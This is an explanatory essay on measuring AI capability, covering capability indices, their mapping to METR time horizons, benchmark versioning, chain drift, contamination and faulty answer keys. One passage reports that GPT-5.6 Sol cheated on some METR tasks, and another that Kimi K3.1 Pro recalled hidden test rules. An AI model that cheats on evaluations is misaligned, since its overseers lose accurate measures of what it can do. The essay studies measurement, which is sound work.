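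The professionals also start each task with little background, so someone who knew the project would be faster. If people with that knowledge took a third of the time on every task, every horizon would be a third as long, but the ratios between horizons would stay the same.

Doublings are a more plausible unit of capability than hours, even though time has a true zero. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. Measured in hours, that one release added as much capability as the whole previous history of AI, rather than just one more doubling. Hardly anyone would accept that description, which is a good reason to use the logarithm, but the reason comes from intuition about AI and not from the time measurements.

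### From capability to hours

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their capability estimates to the log of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models that had both and keeping the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85, and the line gives

horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

with the horizon in minutes, to judge by the values it produces. An R² of 0.85 leaves room for sizeable errors. If one standard deviation in horizons is a factor of five, the typical error is still a factor of about 1.9. The same exercise with single benchmarks gave a median R² of 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

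| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate, as Lee gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 3 hours |

The agreement is very close, though it is a weak test, since some of these models probably helped to fit the line. (METR's own page also gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The likely reason is that METR (2026) later enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated older models, which shows how far a horizon can move while the model stays the same.)

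The formula implies that the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. Converting between the scales with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 gives about 4.5 ECI points per doubling, close to the five that Epoch AI reported when it launched the index. So a ten-point increase meant a horizon roughly four times as long, at least for models with horizons between a few minutes and a few hours.

### Testing the mapping on newer models

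*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* applied the same idea to Anthropic's index, using values read off a chart in a system card. The fit for the 50% horizon was even tighter, with an R² above 0.99. It predicted 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used the same correlation and also got about 40 hours for Mythos.

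Donahue (2026) made a rival prediction in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* before METR had published a result. Donahue regressed horizons on a different set of IRT capability scores, got an R² of 0.977 on 14 reasoning models, and predicted about 16 hours. Both fits were nearly perfect, but their predictions for the next model differed by a factor of 2.5.

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Both predictions fall inside that interval, so the measurement could not distinguish between them. METR's longest task was 30 hours, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. As of May 2026, it had no horizon for Opus 4.7.

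The horizon at 80% reliability is a better test because it stays within the range of the tasks. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic's index predicted 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, and METR's chart shows about 4. The prediction was fairly close, off by about half a doubling, or roughly two ECI points.

The formula from Ho and colleagues is now mostly out of range too. It would give Claude Fable 5.2, with an ECI of 174, a horizon of about 124 hours. Even for Opus 4.6, METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, equivalent to about 17 ECI points, which is wide enough for both a straight line and a noticeably bent one to pass through.

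A model's measured horizon also depends on how its attempts are scored. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on some tasks. Counting the cheating as failure gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The lowest and highest estimates differ by more than four and a half doublings, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

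### Hours of which work?

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether they were solved. Naam compares them with work inside AI companies. He estimates that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools) and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. The estimates of METR's horizon derived from the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

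A constant ratio of 33 would lower every horizon by five doublings but leave the spacing between them unchanged, so the unit would keep its meaning. METR has found something like this across fields, where horizons differ greatly in length but follow similar exponential trends. Naam, however, argues that the gap at OpenAI is widening. If so, an ECI point corresponds to a smaller increase in working time in real research than on METR's tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has a similar worry about Anthropic's index, which METR says covers easily verified tasks and could overstate the real improvement.

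Adding longer tasks extends the range of a time-horizon measure, but doesn't make it a measure of judgement. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the exponential trend continued on some capabilities. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

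### Can one number describe a model?

Using a capability index assumes that there is a single quantity to measure. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is evidence for such a quantity. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was nearly as high between subject categories (0.68) as within them (0.79).

Some of that agreement comes from time because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two skills are unrelated except that both improve with release date. If release date accounts for four times as much variance in each skill as everything else, the skills correlate at 0.8. Among models from a single season, release date might account for only a quarter as much variance as everything else, and the correlation would then be 0.2.

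Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the variation in benchmark scores that a common factor leaves unexplained. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the sum uncorrelated with the first that captures the most of the rest, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second, which was only borderline significant compared with random data, had positive weights on tests of computer use and other long tasks, and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

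This second component can't contain much of the overall trend, because it is uncorrelated with the first, which rises with release date. But it affects which company seems to be ahead. An index with more computer-use tests would favour Claude, and the dates when the record passes from one company to another could change.

It also affects the size of the unit. Of the two models that anchor the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the five highest on this component and GPT-5 is among the five lowest. If extra computer-use tests shrank the raw distance between them by 10%, Epoch AI would still label that distance 20 points, so every other distance would grow by 11%, but the ratios between growth rates would not change.

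Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strong first component. One deep ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar either way, but in the second case, ten points gained in 2026 could reflect a different mix of skills from ten points gained in 2023.

### Four abilities instead of one

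A single number fails more obviously when the scale includes people as well as AI models, because no single ordering of benchmarks by difficulty fits both groups. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse.

A four-axis extension of the ECI from around September 2026 handles this by giving each model, and each of nine human groups, four abilities. Apart from an allowance for guessing, the expected score is

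σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where the θs are the abilities, the a's are how much each one counts on the benchmark, and d is the difficulty. The axes came out as abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work (long tasks with many steps) and older question-answering tests. This version predicts held-out scores much better than a single axis does.

Separating the axes gives several trends instead of one. On scientific knowledge, the best models have passed every human group, including committees of experts. On agentic work, they had reached roughly the level of a skilled generalist by summer 2026. On abstract puzzles, they were still behind the experts. The fourth axis has no usable recent trend because nobody has run most of its old tests on frontier models.

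This approach relies more heavily on assumptions. With only 6% of the table filled, the data alone did not determine a single set of axes, so the fit also assumes that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The second assumption builds some progress into the estimates, which the ECI avoids by leaving out dates. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on puzzles.

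### What agreement with other rankings shows

Zhu compared a capability scale with two outside measures. The rank correlation with the ECI was 0.93 across 504 models. The correlation with LMArena, which ranks models by human preference, was −0.70 across 69 models (negative only because LMArena gives the best model rank 1). Zhu remarks that almost any competent measure would pass these checks. The ECI comparison also isn't very independent, since both scales draw on Epoch AI's collection of scores.

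In a stricter check, Zhu used answers to individual questions to fit a separate ability scale within each of five benchmarks, then compared each scale with the overall one. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10.

These figures provide little information about spacing, because a rank correlation depends only on order. The rank correlations between the three measures in the table of four models are all exactly 1, even though the measures have different shapes. Zhu also found that removing suspect benchmarks left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the spacing enough to alter the price index built on it. An ordinary correlation isn't much more sensitive to spacing. The numbers from 1 to 10 correlate at 0.97 with their squares, although the steps between the squares grow from 3 to 19.

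Comparing the gaps is more informative. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the step from GPT-4 to o1 is 1.8 times as large as the step from o1 to GPT-5. The ratio is 1.7 in the early ECI values and 1.5 in doublings of METR's horizon, but only a quarter when the horizon is measured in hours.

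## Replacing benchmarks without breaking the series

The Substack writer datamager used Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index to see how much the best AI model had improved since January 2025. The index's top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although models had plainly improved. The company's own announcements also show a decline, from GPT-5's leading score of 68 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis*, 2025) to Claude Opus 5's leading score of 63 on 6 August 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

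Artificial Analysis computes its index as a weighted average and has added harder tests to it. The version history on its methodology page shows how often this has happened.

| Version | In use | Changes to the tests | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | August 2025 | One new long-context test | 68 |
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | Two new agentic tests | 73 |
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | Three in, three out | 50 in January, 64.9 in June |
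| 4.1 | June to August 2026 | Three upgrades, one out | 60 |
| 4.1.1 | August to September 2026 | New graders, one updated test | 63 |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September 2026 | Two in, one out, then two replacements | 53 |

The biggest fall, from 73 to 50, came with version 4.0 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*). Scores for individual models also fell. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on 9 June. A week later, the model scored 60 on version 4.1, and by version 4.3 its score was down to 50.

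Artificial Analysis has good reasons to change its tests. In September, it dropped GPQA Diamond, which had saturated, and doubled the weight of private test sets to make gaming harder. It had held back earlier updates to keep the index stable during major launches. The company also moves its published results to each new version, so problems arise only when someone compares scores from pages published in different years. The current version, 5.0.1, includes none of the eight tests from August 2025, unless HLE-Diamond counts as a continuation of Humanity's Last Exam.

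### Linking and equating

Educational testing has the same problem, because exams need new questions every year. Linking means putting scores from different tests on one scale. Equating is a stricter kind of linking, for tests so alike that it makes no difference which one a person took. Most AI benchmark replacements allow linking but not equating. For example, MMLU-Pro has different questions from MMLU, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) does not treat it as a new form of MMLU.

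An analyst can carry a series across a change of tests in four main ways:

- run both versions for a while and convert new scores into old ones with a shift, a ratio or a straight line;
- hold the difficulty and slope of some benchmarks fixed;
- hold the capability of some models fixed;
- re-estimate the whole series at every update.

### Five models with scores on both versions

Five models have published scores from both before and after Artificial Analysis' changes of September 2026. The old scores in the table come from version 4.1, in posts from June and July (Artificial Analysis, 2026), except for Opus 5's, which comes from version 4.1.1, an update that moved most models by less than a point. The new scores are the ones Artificial Analysis published with version 4.3. The last three columns convert each new score back to the old scale.

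| Model | Old score | New score | Shift | Ratio | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 62.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | 50.6 | 49.3 | 51.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | none | 53 | 65.6 | 68.8 | 63.6 |

The five old scores average 55 and the new ones 42.4. The shift therefore adds 12.6 points to each new score, and the ratio multiplies it by 55/42.4, or about 1.30. The straight line matches the spread of the scores as well as their average. The old scores have a standard deviation 0.81 times that of the new ones, which gives

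old score ≈ 55 + 0.81 × (new score − 42.4)

The line fits best, with no error much above one point. The shift is off by more than three points for MiMo-V2.5-Pro and the ratio by more than eight, because weak models lose more points on the new tests than strong models do.

GPT-6 Astra came out after version 4.1.1, so it needs a converted score. Compared with Opus 5's published 63, it leads by 0.6 points using the line, 2.6 using the shift and 5.8 using the ratio. Much of that disagreement comes from comparing a converted score with an unconverted one. Converting both scores the same way puts Astra's lead between 1.6 and 2.6 points. Both models also have scores on version 4.3, where Astra leads by two points, and a direct comparison like this should be used instead of a link whenever one is available.

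The choice of models matters as much as the formula. With only the top three, the old and new scores happen to have equal spreads, so the line would have a slope of 1 and shift every score by 11.3 points. The 16-point fall among lower-scoring models could not be detected from those three.

The spread of METR's time horizons changed in a similar way between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its test suite. Seven AI systems have horizons from both versions, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) fits a slope of 1.206 between them on a log scale (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). One doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If every old horizon were multiplied by the same factor, the old part of the series would still grow too slowly compared with the new part. The paper recommends choosing the shared systems or questions in advance, from different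 model families and from across the earlier range of scores.

A straight line can also fail, since a weighted average of benchmark scores has no reason to follow one. Item response theory moves the linking from scores to the scale underneath. Suppose an analyst fits the old and new data separately and gets two capability scales, related by

new capability = A × old capability + B

The same conversion applies to difficulties, while slopes are divided by A. The analyst picks the A and B that bring the two predicted score curves for each shared benchmark as close together as possible. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) calls this the common solution and adds that the shared questions don't have to behave identically in both fits.

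### Zhu's ten anchor benchmarks

Zhu avoids the second fit by fixing the scale with anchor benchmarks, which stay in place while others come and go. The rule for choosing them predates the estimation, which makes it harder to pick anchors for the answer they give. A benchmark qualifies if it has

- at least ten scores from models released before 1 July 2024 and at least ten from later models;
- a standard deviation of at least ten percentage points among the later models' scores.

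The first condition ensures that the benchmark links the two periods, and the second excludes benchmarks that no longer distinguish between recent models. Ten of the 64 benchmarks qualify: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, GSM8K, MATH Level 5, the mock AIME contest, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, the AI2 ARC science questions, WeirdML and METR's time horizons.

Zhu then fits the capability model in two stages. The first uses only the ten anchors and the 480 models with scores on them to estimate each anchor's difficulty and slope, with GPQA Diamond's difficulty set to 0 and its slope to 1. The second holds those values fixed and estimates the difficulties and slopes of the other 54 benchmarks and the capabilities of all 782 models. A handful of odd scores on a new benchmark can then distort that benchmark's estimated difficulty, but not the scale that links 2023 to 2026.

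Any defect in an anchor spreads to the whole scale. Checking whether the anchors still measure the same thing is a separate task. When Zhu dropped six suspect anchors and refitted, the estimated annual fall in AI prices at constant capability shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 in logs, using point estimates of capability. The exact minimum number of scores matters much less. Five candidates are within one model of it, but raising it from ten to twenty changed the main estimate of the price fall only from 0.50 to 0.48.

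The spread condition is also weaker than it looks. All three benchmarks that Zhu counts as saturated are anchors, including HellaSwag, which reached saturation in 2023. HellaSwag presumably still qualifies because developers keep releasing small models that do badly on it. It can help place those models, but it gives almost no information about the distance between an old frontier model and a new one.

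### Models as anchors

The argument for anchoring on models is that questions can leak into training data, whereas a model with fixed weights does not change. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out another advantage. A tester can give every question to the same group of AI models, but people can rarely sit every version of an exam. The paper therefore uses the models as the "common persons" that link separate sets of questions.

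Datamager applied the idea to Artificial Analysis' history. The company no longer shows its old leaderboards, so datamager recovered them from the Internet Archive and replayed four versions of the index in order. A model's value never changes once it is set. When a new benchmark arrives, the scores of models already on the scale determine its difficulty, and the benchmark then helps to place later models. If every model scores 15% on a new test, the method assigns the test a high difficulty instead of lowering the models' values.

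The scale puts GPT-4 Turbo at 530, o1 at 1200 as of its launch in December 2024, GPT-5 at 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1900. The index rose by 329 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, over roughly the year in which Artificial Analysis' top score fell.

Adding benchmarks left the old values exactly unchanged because the method forbids changes to them. Measuring the frozen models again with a new set of tests was a more informative check. Their values stayed within 1%, while the same change of version moved Artificial Analysis' published scores by about 30% on average. One percent of 1900 is 19 points, or two to three weeks of progress at the rates datamager estimates. Even this check probably overstates the method's stability, because if the frozen models' scores determine the new tests' difficulties, those tests will tend to reproduce the same values.

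Artificial Analysis itself uses model anchors within its index. Its AA-Briefcase test rates models by comparing pairs of their outputs, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort set to 1000. The index freezes each model's rating when the model is added, but the rating on the test's own page can still change. Partly for this reason, Raschka, who keeps a gallery of these scores, copies the official total instead of recomputing it from its parts. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a "Progress Index", which its *AI Trends* page describes as an item response theory estimate across its evaluations.

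Epoch AI scales the ECI to two models, so the scores of all the others can change at the next update. Anchoring every old model is a much stronger constraint because it fixes all their scores.

### Frozen or revised history

Full re-estimation is meant to revise old values. A model from 2024 may have had three scores when it first got an index value and fifteen two years later, and the later estimate is usually better. But a published figure can change after people have quoted it or used it to settle a forecast.

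Repeat-sales house price indices have the same drawback. De Haan and van de Laar see nothing wrong with revision as such, since extra data makes the estimates more precise. Revisions that keep going in one direction, as in Amsterdam, are more worrying because they point to a bias in the early figures. But de Haan and van de Laar say that statistical agencies wouldn't accept continual revisions, even random ones.

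The agencies usually handle this with a rolling window and splicing. The analyst fits the model to, say, the latest 13 months, keeps only the change between the last two months, and adds it to the published series. The next month, the window moves forward by one month. Zhu builds the price index this way, partly because the relation between price and capability changed. One standard deviation of capability added 1.24 to the log price in the first window and 0.63 in the last.

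The three-benchmark example shows how each choice affects the numbers. After period 1, only benchmark A had a pair, and the published index was 1.25. The scores for B and C arrived later.

| Method | Period 1 | Period 2 | Change from period 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimate everything | 1.45 | 3.38 | 1.93 |
| Freeze period 1 and add the re-estimated change | 1.25 | 3.19 | 1.93 |
| Freeze period 1 and fit period 2 to all the pairs | 1.25 | 3.29 | 2.03 |
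| Use windows of two periods and chain them | 1.25 | 2.99 | 1.73 |

Adding the re-estimated change gets the latest growth right but leaves the level permanently 0.20 too low. Fitting period 2 to all the pairs halves the error in the level, but only by moving growth from period 1 into period 2. The smaller error isn't worth this to anyone studying the pace of progress, because a correction to the past then looks like acceleration. The short windows do worst here because C's pair spans two periods and so never fits inside a window. De Haan and van de Laar cite a similar objection for houses, that a rolling window discards homes whose first sale came early in the series.

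The revised series is better for measuring a trend. A frozen series is still useful for settling forecasts and showing what people could have known at the time. An index maker can publish both, as long as each old release stays available under its date.

### Chain drift

A chained series links each version only to the one before it. Multiplying the links, or adding them in logs, also combines their errors. This accumulated error is called chain drift, and it builds up over many short links even when each link looks accurate.

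Artificial Analysis made ten numbered updates between version 2.2 and version 5.0.1, in about fifteen months. Suppose someone linked the versions one after another, and each link had an independent error of one point, about the size of the straight line's larger errors in the five-model example. The standard error over the whole chain would be √10, or 3.2 points. If every link were one point too high, the chain would be ten points too high. A slope 5% too large at each of the ten links would compound, stretching the unit by 63% between one end of the series and the other, enough to make steady progress appear to speed up or slow down.

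AI benchmarks are quite likely to produce errors in the same direction. Suppose the makers of a new test keep only the questions that today's best models get wrong. Those models then score worse on it than an equally capable model that had no part in the selection. If they also serve as anchors, the test looks harder than it is, and the next model to take it gets too high a value. Each new test built this way adds another upward error to the index.

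Freezing the anchors doesn't prevent drift, because Datamager's index is itself a chain. Old models set the difficulty of new tests, those tests place newer models, and the newer models calibrate the next tests. GPT-4 Turbo is of little use for calibrating tests on which it would score close to zero. Drift won't show up in the historical values either, because they stay fixed and any error goes into the new values.

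Long links are the best protection. When Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from the index in June 2026, it kept running the test on new models. Scores like these can connect versions that are several updates apart. They also let an analyst measure drift by comparing the direct link with the sum of the short ones. In the three-benchmark example, the long link C exceeds the sum of the short links A and B by 0.60. A single gap like that could be noise, but if many long links exceeded the chain by that much, the chain would be too low.

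## When a benchmark stops measuring the same thing

Comparing a benchmark's scores from two dates cancels out its difficulty only if the difficulty is the same at both. Instrument drift is a systematic change in what a benchmark score means. Unlike random drift, which moves each benchmark off the common trend in its own direction, instrument drift can push many benchmarks the same way at once. Its main causes are test questions leaking into training data, wrong answer keys capping scores, and testers changing the conditions under which models work.

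Collecting more scores doesn't remove this kind of error. If a more generous setup adds 0.2 to the log-odds of every newer score, the measured change is 0.2 too high whether it comes from 25 benchmarks or 2,500, although the error bars are narrower with 2,500.

By contrast, a tester can reduce run-to-run noise by averaging over several runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

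### Leaked questions

The clearest evidence of a leak is a model that writes out test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four open base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model got a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. The experiment counted a leak only if the model reproduced a different question from the same test in full, with its options and reference answer.

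ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval coding problems, 80% of the GSM8K mathematics problems and 35% of the main GPQA set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%, 0.8% and none. Marking every leaked question as wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four, while DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. (The correction is harsh on the leaked questions, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of them anyway. On the other hand, the strict matching rule misses partial memories.)

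Leaked test content changes the slope of a trend only if models' exposure to it changes over time, and there are signs that it does. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and the earlier Kimi K3 did so on one. Some of any gain between the two could therefore come from knowing the tests. When newer models have seen more of a benchmark, the index rises too fast. Once they have memorised all of it, there is nothing left to gain, so a burst of leakage can look like a surge in capability followed by a slowdown.

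Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the scores of 47 public models on original questions from four benchmarks and on paraphrases of them. A model that has memorised the wording should do better on the originals. The models ranked almost identically on both sets, with a correlation of 0.997, which offers some reassurance about rankings. The method does detect leaks, as models deliberately trained on the test questions gained 19 percentage points more on the originals than on the paraphrases.

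This is less reassuring about trends, because the method can't detect contamination that all the models share equally, and the 47 models date from about 2023 and 2024. If the models of 2026 are all more contaminated than those of 2024, the measured growth between the years could be wrong even if the ranking within each year is right.

### Wrong answer keys

If a benchmark marks correct answers as wrong, even a perfect model scores less than 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Many had tests that required a specific function name or feature the task description never mentioned. If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score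 would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

A ceiling bends the index downwards, and the effect grows as models improve. The table shows an invented benchmark with a slope of 1, where capability rises by one unit at each step.

| Capability minus difficulty | Score with a correct key | Score with an 84% ceiling | Log-odds of the capped score |
|---|---|---|---|
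| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 1.39 |

The measured gains are 0.58 and then 0.34, so steady progress looks like a slowdown. A longer test with the same share of faulty questions has the same ceiling. An analyst who knows the ceiling can correct for it by dividing each score by it before taking log-odds. The joint model of Ho and colleagues has no term for a ceiling, although they note that errors could keep scores below 100%.

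Even a known ceiling on a benchmark's scores is unreliable if models have seen information about the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task did not ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release history.

Faulty tests can also be too lenient. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although it could not have exceeded 70% if every broken task were impossible. Models could exceed 70% partly because some tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers found this problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and AI agents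 supervised by a researcher found it in 4.1%. So an audit has to record whether each error raises or lowers the score, as well as how many errors there are.

Correcting a benchmark's answer key can also make scores jump. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Digital Applied (2026) relays that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed similar. An index that compared a May score on the old version with a July score on the new one would count the effect of the corrections as progress.

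### Changed test conditions

When a benchmark requires a model to write and run code, the computing resources available can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same tasks and harness but different limits on computing resources. The score was six points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Some of the difference came from fewer crashes, and the rest came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

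The harness usually matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Scores on simple question-and-answer tests are less sensitive to the setup. One open model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and sampling settings, a range within the noise for 198 questions. Epoch AI also found that most developers' GPQA scores closely match its independent runs, so developer-reported scores aren't necessarily inflated.

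Changes in how a benchmark is run can bias an index in either direction. Better harnesses and larger budgets raise later scores, which makes progress look too fast if the older models keep their old results. But Epoch AI found that the companies hosting open models serve new ones noticeably worse than established ones, which would lower the index's latest point until someone fixes the bugs and repeats the test.

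Subtracting a fixed amount for a change of harness doesn't work well either, because the effect varies by model. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared a basic command-line harness with OpenAI's Codex CLI. The GPT models did better with Codex, but the gap was 25% for GPT-5 and only 4% for GPT-5.4. Often the analyst can't tell which conditions applied. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models. Of those with full text available, only 18.4% stated the date of the evaluation. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

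### Equal capability, different scores

Educational testing has a standard check for this kind of drift. A question shows differential functioning if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right. For a capability index, the groups are older and newer AI models, and the check is whether newer models score higher on a benchmark than older models with the same estimated capability.

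The regression adds one term to the joint model:

log-odds of the score = α × (C − D − γ × new) + noise

Here "new" is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. If γ is zero, the benchmark is equally hard for older and newer models of the same capability. A negative γ means the benchmark has become easier for newer models than their capability explains. An invented example with three pairs of models shows how to estimate γ.

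| Estimated capability | Older model | Newer model | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 71% | 0.41 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 80% | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 87% | 0.38 |

Within each group, log-odds rise by about 1.02 per unit of capability, so α is about 1.02. The newer models are 0.39 ahead on average, which makes γ about −0.39. An index built from this benchmark alone would show 0.39 units of progress between an older and a newer model that are equally capable according to the other benchmarks.

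*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tests for contamination, using scores on the MATH-500 benchmark as a proxy for capability. It checks whether models released after the AIME 2025 mathematics contest did better on the contest than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 results, the shift was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Contamination is possible, but tests may show that some benchmarks have little of it.

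The check requires older and newer models of similar capability, and these are often scarce. When Xiao and Cheng tried to compare models by whether a benchmark was already public, the unexposed group contained only a few old, weak models. On GSM8K, the estimated advantage of exposed models was +1.72 when every question had equal weight and −0.78 when more precise estimates had more weight. Because the sign depends on the weighting, the result provides no evidence about contamination.

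### Zhu's audit of the anchor benchmarks

Zhu ran this check on the ten anchor benchmarks. The preferred comparison was between models released before a benchmark's publication and models released after it, because only the later ones could have trained on its questions. Seven anchors were too old for this comparison because too few models came out before them. GPQA Diamond had seven earlier models, GSM8K had one, and the other five had none.

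Zhu fell back on grouping models by calendar year of release, which was possible for nine anchors. Newer models are stronger, so they score nearer the top of a benchmark, where scores flatten out, and this alone can look like differential functioning. Zhu therefore added a squared capability term, which lets the benchmark's curve bend, before testing for a difference between groups. Six of the nine anchors still showed a difference: MMLU, WinoGrande, AI2 ARC, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K.

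Zhu then removed those six and refitted the scale. The ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the hedonic price index, which uses the scale to adjust for capability, changed a lot. How much it changed depends on how Zhu treats the uncertainty in each model's capability.

| Treatment of capability | Yearly fall in log price, all ten anchors | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
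|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates, taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Imprecise estimates pulled towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Random draws from each estimate's uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

The point estimate of the yearly price decline changes from 59% to 32%. The difference could be zero with random draws, the treatment Zhu had chosen in advance.

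Both versions use the same posted prices, and the average capability of the models on sale rises by about the same amount, 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and 1.55 without the six. But a model one standard deviation more capable typically costs 2.7 times as much with all ten anchors and 1.6 times as much without the six, so the same capability gain is worth about half as much in log price without them.

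This also applies to a trend index because both kinds of index use the distances between models, which a ranking doesn't determine. The average gain hardly moved when the six anchors were removed, so removing them wouldn't necessarily halve the measured growth in capability. The risk is to claims about changes in pace. With all ten anchors, the log price difference per standard deviation of capability fell from 1.24 to 0.63 over the period, and without the six it rose from 0.27 to 0.49. The direction of change depended on the scale even though both scales ranked the models almost identically, and the same could happen with acceleration.

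The audit is weaker evidence of contamination because models from different years differ in much more than exposure to the test. For example, newer models have had more training in step-by-step reasoning, which probably helps more with GSM8K's math problems than with HellaSwag's sentence endings. The kinds of models people test and the harnesses they use also change. Zhu's results table gives p-values but not the direction of each difference, so newer models could have done worse than expected on a flagged anchor.

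The four remaining anchors may not be clean either. The preferred comparison could be applied only to three of them (WeirdML, METR's time horizons and the mock AIME contest), and all three failed it after the ceiling correction. For the mock AIME, the p-value fell from 0.25 without the correction to below 0.0001 with it, so that result depends heavily on the assumed curve. Only MATH Level 5 passed every test that applied to it, with a p-value of 0.059.

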